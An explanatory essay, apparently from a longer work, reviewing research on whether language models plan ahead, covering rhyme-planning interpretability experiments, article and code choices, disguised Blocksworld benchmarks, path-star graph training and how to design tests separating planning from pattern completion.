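The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on a given sound. A model could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then look for a rhyming word, but it might not find one that fits. Or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it. Couplets have become a standard test of planning because researchers know where the rhyme will fall and can try to change it by editing the model's hidden states several words earlier.

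### "Rabbit" at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in full Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one on Dallas. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning jointly favouring "rabbit" once it reached the end of the line.

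To trace the computation, they used an auxiliary network that imitates Claude's feed-forward networks and has 30 million features. They worked backwards from "rabbit" and graphed which features had influenced which others. An important part of the graph was at the line break, before the second line began. Features at the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidates then influenced the choice of the last word.

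The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also replaced both candidates with a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". The new line ended in "habit", and since hunger can simply be a habit, it no longer needed a comparison. We would expect this if Claude had chosen the ending first and then written towards it.

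To see how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and with "green", "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Both lines lead naturally to their new endings.

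Other lines show less preparation for the final word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green". This counts as a success because the line ends in "green", although none of the earlier words lead to it. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as well as the word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned in the others, or the auxiliary network may have lacked the relevant features. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter, and they describe the published examples as a biased sample. The couplet therefore shows that Claude can plan a line around a word, but not how often it does.

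### The same couplet in a small model

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same first line. Testing every feature at every layer and position would have taken millions of runs, so they narrowed the search in stages. For each token the model was about to write, they first found the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position that mattered most for choosing it. They then kept the combinations that pointed to a later token and grouped them by that token.

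They then suppressed each group, applied their criteria for planning and improvisation to the text that followed, and searched backwards for the earliest position where a plan took effect.

When Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", none of the groups passed the test for planning. In the prediction of "habit", the researchers found some features that responded to sounds such as "et" and others that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The word fitted both, since a habit is something one feels compelled to do. The features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the final word. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

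### Looking back at the rhyme word

A model can rhyme reliably without planning if it attends to the first line before writing the rhyming word. Hanna and Ameisen describe how Qwen-3 14B, the largest model whose features they examined, did this. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line and carry the sound "-ayed" into the second, which eventually led it to write "laid".

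The sound was available throughout, but it belonged to a word already on the page. Someone who glances back at "stayed" before choosing the last word hasn't planned that word either. To distinguish the two methods, let $r$ be the sound at the end of the first line, $m$ the words of the second line up to the last one, and $e$ the last word. Everything also depends on the rest of the first line, which the notation leaves out. For a model that only looks back at the end,

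$$p(m, e \mid r) = p(m)\, p(e \mid m, r).$$

For a model that prepares for the rhyme,

$$p(m, e \mid r) = p(m \mid r)\, p(e \mid m, r).$$

In the first case the middle words do not depend on the rhyme, and in the second they do.

Some experiments alter the model's hidden state at the last word of the first line. If researchers make "stayed" look like "night" inside the model, even a model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming word will use the "-ight" sound. The new rhyme would appear whether or not the model had planned, so it shows only where the model gets its information.

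### Where the rhyme is kept

The line break is a more interesting place to look because it has no sound of its own. If a model stores information about the rhyme there, it has moved that information before it needs to write the rhyme. Ma and Rui searched for such information in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The probes could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line, at least in the largest model of each family. This advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. It was also specific to couplets. In ordinary text, probes predicting a token eight places ahead, about the distance from the line break to the rhyme, did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

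They then patched in hidden states from couplets with another rhyme. For example, one first line ended in "a sudden sense of fright", and its counterpart ended in "fear". When the patch succeeded, the model continued the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when the researchers replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position.

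| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which patching at the line break had a clear effect. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the effect peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because they used only five pairs of prompts and the effect varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. Patching at the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as the line break gained influence. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff. Five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, account for nearly all of the handoff.

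The other large models apparently relied on the rhyme word itself, so the information the probes detected at their line breaks may have been a by-product of attending to the previous word.

Maar and colleagues reached a similar result by steering. Steering at the last word redirected rhymes in all 23 models they tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Size alone can't explain this, since Gemma2 9B is much smaller than several models that showed no such effect.

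*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested two even smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the model had to finish a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose last line broke off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "about" and injected "around" at each position in turn. Intervening at the final position, just before the missing word, raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent, but intervening earlier hardly changed it.

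The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Anthropic's result. A revised version from July 2026 acknowledges that intervening at the line break has no effect in these models. If an injection works only immediately before the rhyming word, there are no words in between for a plan to influence, so by the criteria of Nainani and colleagues it is evidence of improvisation.

### Whether the line prepares for the rhyme

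Finding the rhyme at the line break doesn't show that the model uses it to choose the middle words. Maar and colleagues tested this with ten rhyme sounds. For each sound, they used 85 first lines to compute a steering direction and kept 20 more for the test. They steered at a single token and generated 1,000 couplets for each pair of sounds. When steered, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering.

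The researchers then turned off the steering and gave each model the second line alone, without its last word. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line already led toward it. The models completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one.

In the published examples, the words that prepare for the rhyme often make up only a short phrase. After a first line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B began the next line with "And stood for years, enduring" and could end it with "every trick" or, when steered, "sun and rain". The words "sun and" certainly prepare for "rain", but the rest of the line is the same in both versions. In this model, the two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information also affect the output mainly towards the end of the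 line.

A model could pass the gap-filling test without planning the rhyme. Words that rhyme with "night" include "light" and "bright", so a steering direction for "-ight" may also push the model towards writing about light. It would then write "bathed in a golden", and "light" would follow because it fits the subject. Ordinary couplets have the same problem, since a first line about a dark night suggests both the subject and the rhyme of the second. A model could also have learned which words tend to come before such rhymes without representing the rhyme in advance, just as it could learn the right probability of "an" without having a noun ready.

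Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test. They collected 985 first lines. When a model had rhymed a couplet correctly, they weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. The steering also changed the middle words. The researchers then gave the model either the original line or the steered one, with the last word removed, and kept steering towards the new rhyme.

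If the steered words prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from the steered line than from the unsteered one. Steering changed the middle words, but the model was about equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed a slight trend in the expected direction.

This result doesn't directly contradict the gap-filling test. While the steering remains on, the model can look back and find the new sound, so a little preparation may make no measurable difference. Even a small clue in the middle words can matter once the first line is gone. The middle words may therefore slightly favour the rhyme, even though the model chooses it mainly by looking back.

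Hanna and Ameisen also found possible short-range plans in their larger models. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the phrase that introduced it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before "in the night". This fits the short phrases in the examples from Gemma2 9B.

Most open models also seem to represent a sound rather than a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", and could change a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models.

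### "An" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" allows a simpler test because only the article depends on the target noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of occupations and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right noun takes "an" in 105 of them. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Larger models did better on the "an" cases, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of them right.

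In that model, features for the coming noun were active before the article, and switching them off made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying these features by five in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When these two models wrongly chose "a", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but not use it reliably.

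The noun features affect the choice of article largely through other features, including ones that represent that choice. When the researchers changed the noun features but prevented them from influencing any other features, the effect became much weaker. If strengthening "accountant" raised the score of "an" only because the two are similar inside the network, the effect would have stayed about the same.

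The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit and never choose the article separately. Hanna and Ameisen address this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The model is less likely to have stored "is 1" as a unit, yet features for the number influenced the verb. Small models could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so they computed the right number without using it to choose the verb. In Spanish, where the noun determines "el" or "la", the researchers found few features for the noun, and changing them had little effect.

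Maar and colleagues studied the choice between "a" and "an" in answers to ordinary questions. For example, "What large mammal is endangered?" could be answered with "an elephant" or "a whale". They computed a steering direction from questions about each animal and applied it at the end of the question, before the answer began. Steering towards "whale" made that answer more common, and in all 23 models, steering towards nouns that take "a" also made "a" more common and "an" less common. Steering worked less well on questions that strongly suggested the other noun.

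These results hold even for models with 1 billion parameters, but the smallest Qwen models in the other study never wrote "an". The prompts may explain part of the difference. Maar and colleagues chose easy questions and put two examples before each one, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so the prompt gave even a small model evidence that the article mattered.

Steering might also change only the article, which could then lead the model to a suitable noun. Maar and colleagues checked for this with numbers in Gemma3 27B. One question described seven keys, four of which were lost, and the answer began "Now there". The correct continuation is "are 3". When they steered towards "1", the model wrote "is" in 93 per cent of cases and gave the number as 1 in 58 per cent. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have carried information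 about the number as well as the verb. But the effect was unusually strong in this example. Across all the test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9 per cent of cases.

### Planning in code

Writing a program can also require planning, because an early choice often determines which later steps are possible. Nainani and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on 60 basic Python exercises that it could solve. They classified the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and the other 36 gave no clear result.

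In one exercise, Gemma had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began with "digits.sort()", which puts the digits in order. Features for "sort" were active before it wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed them, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the digits and produced a program that failed. The choice of "digits" therefore depended on "sort", which the model had not yet written, much as "an" depends on "accountant".

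Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and the formula includes the term $n + 2$. The researchers trace the plan for this "2" back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. But at "find" the model had not yet read what to find, so the feature for "2" could not yet have been part of a plan for this formula, though it may have influenced the program.

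The researchers also gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 exercises on which the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which that version had planned. This is consistent with the base version being worse at planning, although those 13 exercises may also have been harder in other ways.

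### Why the studies disagree

The studies looked for different targets and did not all measure what happened to the words before them.

| Study | Models | Target | Words before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rhyme word | Often change to suit it |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A specific token | Unaffected in the couplet, affected in some programs |
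| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | A rhyme sound or a noun | Lead to the rhyme more often than chance; the article suits the noun |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | A rhyme sound, a noun or a number | The article or verb suits the target; little preparation for rhymes |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70B | A rhyme sound | Not tested |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. When steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model has represented the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui describe the same kind of result as the model going back to the rhyme word. Their description seems safer for rhymes, because the last word of the first line already contains the sound the model needs. But it doesn't apply to the question about an endangered mammal, which contains neither "elephant" nor "whale",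 so the steering there must have affected an answer that was still to come.

The tools may also explain why only Claude appears to plan whole lines around a particular word. Anthropic used 30 million features, while Jacopin used two sets for Gemma 2 2B, one with about 426,000 and the other with 2.5 million. A small set may have a feature for a sound but none for "rabbit". But the tools are probably not the only reason, since steering without any such features also failed to control specific words reliably in Gemma 2 9B. Claude may be more capable. The improvement with size in Qwen-3 gives some reason to expect more planning in current frontier models, which none of these studies tested.

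### Could steering create the plan?

Injecting a word shows that a model can write towards it, but the model may not have been writing towards any word before the injection. Hanna and Ameisen injected features for single words into neutral children's stories. Nothing in the stories called for "night" or "dream", but the larger models sometimes wrote phrases that led to the injected word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Similarly, Claude was able to prepare for "green" when it was injected into the poem about the moon, but had shown no sign of planning to use it.

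Suppressing a feature is a better test because it targets something the model already represents. But researchers often do more than remove the feature. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original value. This pushes the model away from a concept and could change the text even if the features had contributed little to it.

The experiment on articles avoids this problem. Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero, which can't introduce a new plan, and the model became worse at choosing "an". Setting random features to zero only occasionally did harm. The model was therefore already using its representation of the noun before the intervention.

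For couplets, Maar and colleagues offer some evidence that doesn't depend on steering. A feature in Gemma2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, it was also active at the line break after the first line, when the second rhyming word was still to come, but not after the second line. Both lines end in the same sound, so if the activity had merely carried over from the previous word, it should have appeared after both.

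The researchers also prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the line break while it wrote the second line. It still rhymed well, presumably because it could attend to the last word of the first line. It also rhymed well when they blocked that word instead, and failed only when they blocked both. So this model can use the rhyme it has stored at the line break, but it doesn't need to.

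## Does the ability survive when the problem is unfamiliar?

Most experiments on hidden states require access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. A simpler test needs only the model's answers. Researchers reword problems that the model can solve, keeping their structure, and see whether it still succeeds. Rewording should make little difference if the model works out each solution from the rules in the prompt, but the model should do much worse if it relies on the resemblance to problems in its training data.

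### A puzzle in disguise

Blocksworld is a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades. A hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down, or stack it on another block. The hand holds one block at a time, and it can't move or stack onto a block that has another block on top.

Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to have blue on yellow and yellow on red. The shortest solution moves red to the table, then yellow onto red, and finally blue onto yellow. A player who puts blue on yellow before moving yellow achieves half of the goal sooner, but then has to take the pair apart because yellow can't be moved with a block on top of it.

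| Step | Plain version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Feast a from b |
| 2 | Put down red | Succumb a |
| 3 | Pick up yellow | Attack c |
| 4 | Stack yellow on red | Overcome c from a |
| 5 | Pick up blue | Attack b |
| 6 | Stack blue on yellow | Overcome b from c |

The disguised version uses the vocabulary listed in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024). Its prompt gives the same rules in the new words. For example, one can attack an object only if "planet" and "province" are true of it and there is "harmony", which means that the block is on the table, has nothing on top, and the hand is empty. If $\sigma$ is the renaming and $n^*(P)$ the length of the shortest solution to a problem $P$, then

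$$n^*(\sigma(P)) = n^*(P).$$

A conventional planning program ignores what the names mean, so it does equally well on both versions.

### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of disguise part of a standard test for language models. Valmeekam's group, which includes Kambhampati, has tested one model after another on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Software executes each proposed plan and accepts any that reaches the goal.

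These problems are small. The number of ways to arrange $n$ blocks in stacks is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{k!}\binom{n-1}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of stacks. This gives 13 arrangements for three blocks and 501 for five. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved without an example in the prompt, as reported by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

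| Model | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The first three models evidently depended on the familiar words. This dependence is even clearer in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, where a language model trained to write plans, but never on disguised problems, solved none of them. It tended to answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld instead of following the new rules.

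Unfamiliar words were not GPT-4's only difficulty. When Valmeekam and colleagues included the translation back into ordinary words in the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent of the disguised problems. It was good at translating between equivalent descriptions and could solve about 35 per cent of the plain problems, so it should have scored close to 35 per cent by translating each disguised problem and then solving it. This shortfall resembles the compositionality gap in two-hop questions.

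The preview version of o1 was the first model to solve many disguised problems. With random strings in place of misleading words like "feast", it still solved 224 of the 600, although the researchers had also changed the format of the prompt. It did poorly on larger problems, solving only 26 of 110 undisguised problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and took at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

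Replacing all the words at once doesn't show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. They used Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024.

| Names replaced | Problems solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| All | 16 |

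The decline looks gradual, as we would expect if planning comes in degrees. But with 40 problems, the difference between neighbouring rows could easily be chance, and the average can also fall gradually if performance on each problem drops suddenly at a different stage. Some failures were actions that broke the rules, and others were malformed actions. A malformed action may just be a mistake in copying a strange name, so it is weak evidence of a flaw in the plan.

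### How much of the gap remains

Reasoning models have closed most of the gap. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains (sets of rules). The domains include Blocksworld, an elevator delivering passengers, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The models could reason in writing but had no tools. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

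| System | Plain | Disguised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer of the 360 problems when they were disguised, a gap of about 4 percentage points. Each model had one attempt per problem, so chance accounts for some of the differences. On the problems about delivering packages, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more disguised versions than plain ones. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the gap may now be smaller.

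A model may also recognise a disguised problem and use what it remembers about it. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. If memory explained its success, the disguise should have caused a much larger drop in the other four domains, but the drop was seven problems in both groups. The number solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it never recognised.

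Some problems in this test take little search, because a valid plan of any length counts. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, a method that works for any number of blocks. The model beat Scorpion Maidu 45 to 30 on a domain with repetitive actions, but lost 22 to 15 on Sokoban, where one wrong push can trap a box permanently.

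The model may have learned such recipes from its training data. But to use a recipe for blocks on a problem about random strings, it has to work out which string plays which role and keep track of what each action changes. If pattern completion includes patterns this abstract, it no longer predicts failure on unfamiliar wording, which was one of its main predictions.

### Do people also need familiar words?

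Defenders of language models reply that people also do worse on disguised problems, and there is good evidence for this from other puzzles. In 1985, the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The versions had the same structure but different stories, and some took people 16 times as long as others. That difference isn't a reason to conclude that people can't plan.

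The reply shows that a lower score on disguised problems is compatible with planning, but not that models and people fail for the same reasons. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), people did much better than GPT-4 on plain Blocksworld problems. A fair comparison would also need human scores on the disguised problems.

People and models would have to get the same rules and examples, and both would need room for notes, since a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Researchers should also record effort, because comparing scores alone would miss much of the disguise's effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on disguised problems than on plain ones, and Kotovsky's participants likewise took longer. Both groups should also try the problems with a translation key. Many people would probably write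 out the plain version and solve that, which GPT-4 mostly failed to do.

### A graph with several arms

With a disguised puzzle, nobody knows exactly what similar problems the model saw in training. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) avoids this uncertainty by training models on an artificial task. Each problem describes a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length leave one central point. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them.

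For example, a model might be given the connections 3→27, 40→12, 8→31, 40→3, 12→8 and 27→16 and have to write the path from 40 to 16. The path is easy to find backwards, since only 27 leads to 16, only 3 leads to 27, and only 40 leads to 3. But the model has to write it forwards, as 40, 3, 27, 16. After 40 it must choose between 3 and 12, and it can't reliably choose the right one without first tracing the path.

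In ordinary training, the model predicts each step of the correct answer while it sees all the correct steps before it. If $r_i$ is the $i$th step, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

Once the model is given 3, it can predict 27 by finding the connection that begins with 3, without working out where the path leads. Models learn to do this quickly, and most of the remaining loss then comes from choosing the first step. Choosing it correctly takes several lookups in a row, and getting all but one right doesn't improve the prediction. With $|C|$ candidate operations for each of $l$ lookups, training may have to search $|C|^l$ combinations with almost no sign of which are closer to the solution.

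Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. They trained a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and a non-transformer model called Mamba on 200,000 examples each. The table shows how often each model wrote the correct path on new graphs with five arms.

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
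|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| Answer in reverse order | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Earlier steps hidden | 0% | 99% | 0% |

After ordinary training, the models did no better than picking one of the five arms at random. With two arms they got about half the paths right, and with ten about a tenth. When the researchers supplied a random first step in the five-arm graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99 per cent of the time, whether or not it was the right one.

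Reversing the answer removes the difficulty, because each step then needs only one lookup. In the last row, the researchers replaced the correct earlier steps with a meaningless token, so the model couldn't rely on them. GPT-2 Large learned the end of the path first and the beginning last. It had to work out the rest of the path in its hidden states to write the first step correctly. This shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead over a whole short answer. But smaller models couldn't learn the task this way, nor could GPT-2 Large with 20 arms or much longer paths.

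An improviser can match a planner only if it has the right probabilities. These experiments show that ordinary training doesn't always provide them, even on problems like those the model has practised. This fits the results of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, whose small models found long routes more reliably when trained to predict several tokens at once.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero in the second chapter, and a later chapter reveals that the friend was a double agent. A model could learn to write the revelation from the earlier events without learning that the author had to think of it before writing the betrayal. It would then write betrayals at random and explain them afterwards. The researchers haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. A reasoning model could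 also avoid the failure by first writing out the path backwards.

### The same graph in the weights

The result changed completely when the model had to remember the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on one fixed path-star graph with up to 50,000 points. The training data included every connection, in both directions, and the paths for some arms. They then named the end of another arm and asked for the path to it from the centre. Training had included each connection in this arm but never the whole path.

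On some graphs, the model got all of these paths right. It could choose the first step on unfamiliar arms even when the researchers had trained it only on the connections and first steps. This is surprising because the path could be up to ten connections long, and training gave no help with the steps in between.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by how the model stores the connections. In the usual account, each point $u$ has an arbitrary list of numbers $\Phi(u)$, and a separate matrix $W$ records which points are neighbours. The score for moving from $u$ to $v$ is then

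$$\Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v),$$

which is high only for neighbours. To get from one end of an arm to the other, the model would have to look up one neighbour after another. In what they call geometric memory, the score is closer to

$$\Phi(u)^{\top} \Phi(v),$$

and training arranges the lists so that points on the same arm resemble each other, even if they never occurred together in training. The model can then pick the neighbour of the centre that most resembles the end point. One comparison replaces up to ten lookups.

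In the trained model, the embeddings of an arm's first and last points did resemble each other more than they resembled those of points on other arms, even when the training text contained only single connections. The researchers can't fully explain why training produces this arrangement, since simple lookups could also have fitted the data.

So a model can choose a first step that suits a distant end without tracing the path between them. It effectively worked out the connection during training, much as the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned the results of a search. This also weakens the argument that a model's layers limit how many facts it can link. However, the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and models don't generally combine facts better from memory than from the prompt. Large language models combined far more real facts when the prompt supplied them than when they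 had to recall them.

### Long puzzles and written plans

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with versions that don't reason first, such as DeepSeek-R1 with V3. It tested them on the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, river crossings and a game of jumping checkers. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while reasoning helped on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model scored zero once the puzzles got complex enough.

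Critics objected to how the study measured failure. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every one. If a move takes ten tokens, 13 disks require about 82,000 tokens, which may be more than a model can write. Some of the river crossings also had no solution, so every answer to them counted as a failure. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs can't cross if the boat holds three people. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that such tests should separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long answer.

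Even when the answer fits, a long list of moves mostly tests execution. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so a model that knew the method and got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish without a mistake in only about 36 per cent of attempts (0.999¹⁰²³).

The objections don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. The Apple researchers suggest that the harder river crossings are rare on the web, as the pattern-completion view would predict. But these models are from early 2025, and later ones can follow much longer plans. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the elevator problem. A model would need to be about 99.96 per cent accurate per step to have an even chance of doing this. Delivering passengers one at a time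 solves that problem, though, so the plan is better evidence that GPT-5 can carry out a long procedure than that it can search for a solution.

Does a model follow the plan it writes in its chain of thought? The Apple researchers tested something close to this by putting the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The models only had to carry it out, but they failed at about the same number of disks as without it. Models made similar execution mistakes when Sinha and colleagues gave them the plan.

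Writing down the current state after each action seems to help somewhat. When Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4 an example that did this and told it to do the same, it solved 54 of the 600 disguised Blocksworld problems, compared with 26 after an ordinary example. On the plain problems, its score rose only from 206 to 214.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed its written plan either. Kambhampati's group trained small transformers to solve mazes, and they did about as well when the search records they were trained on were irrelevant. Large reasoning models often gain so much from writing out their reasoning that the text must help produce the answer, but a model could still ignore the strategy it announces and choose its steps in another way. Comparing the plan with the steps would show whether they differ. If they agree, researchers would still have to change the plan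 and see whether the steps change with it.

### Search and ordinary answers

In 2023, GPT-4 could write a coherent essay on almost any subject, yet it solved only one of 600 disguised Blocksworld problems when given no example. Coherent composition therefore doesn't require the ability to find a plan in an unfamiliar domain. It may still require something simpler, such as choosing a noun before its article, and GPT-4's failures on Blocksworld aren't evidence against that. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success doesn't show that it plans its ordinary answers, because it could write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving each plan.

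An ordinary answer usually leaves the writer much more freedom than a Blocksworld plan, which a single impossible action makes invalid. A model that explains why the Roman Republic fell can give the causes in almost any order, and if it forgets one, it can add it later. Most factual questions also name the relations that link the facts, so the model doesn't have to search for a route from one to the next.

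Some ordinary questions resemble the path-star graph. For example, whether a medicine is safe to take with a particular food may depend on which enzyme breaks down the medicine and whether the food blocks that enzyme. A model that begins with "Yes" or "No" before linking these facts may pick the wrong word and then explain it fluently, just as Bachmann and Nagarajan's models followed the wrong arm to its end.

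## How to design a test that separates planning from pattern completion

A model that correctly answers "No" to the question about the medicine may have linked the facts about the enzyme before writing it, recalled the answer from a leaflet, or guessed. A decisive test is one where these explanations predict different results, and researchers have to decide in advance which results would count against planning.

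*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a single-author preprint, distinguishes three claims that a test of planning could support. For a model choosing between two paths through a maze, the claims are that its hidden states contain information about where each path leads (content), that it produced this information by following the paths (computation), and that the information influenced its choice (causal guidance). Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. A model could represent the end of a path because the prompt states it, or follow a path to its end and still choose by a simpler rule.

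Sion took the idea from experiments on rats. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain activity in rats that had stopped at a junction in a maze. The activity represented places ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then along the other. The researchers couldn't have learned this from watching which way the rat eventually turned.

### Reading the path not taken

Sion's prompts described small mazes as lists of rules. The first move, A or B, led to separate branches with rewards at the end, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B had to answer with the letter of the better branch. A probe then used the hidden state just before the answer to predict the second place on the other branch, out of six candidates. It counted as successful only if it was right in both of two related mazes, which random guessing would achieve 1 time in 36 (0.028).

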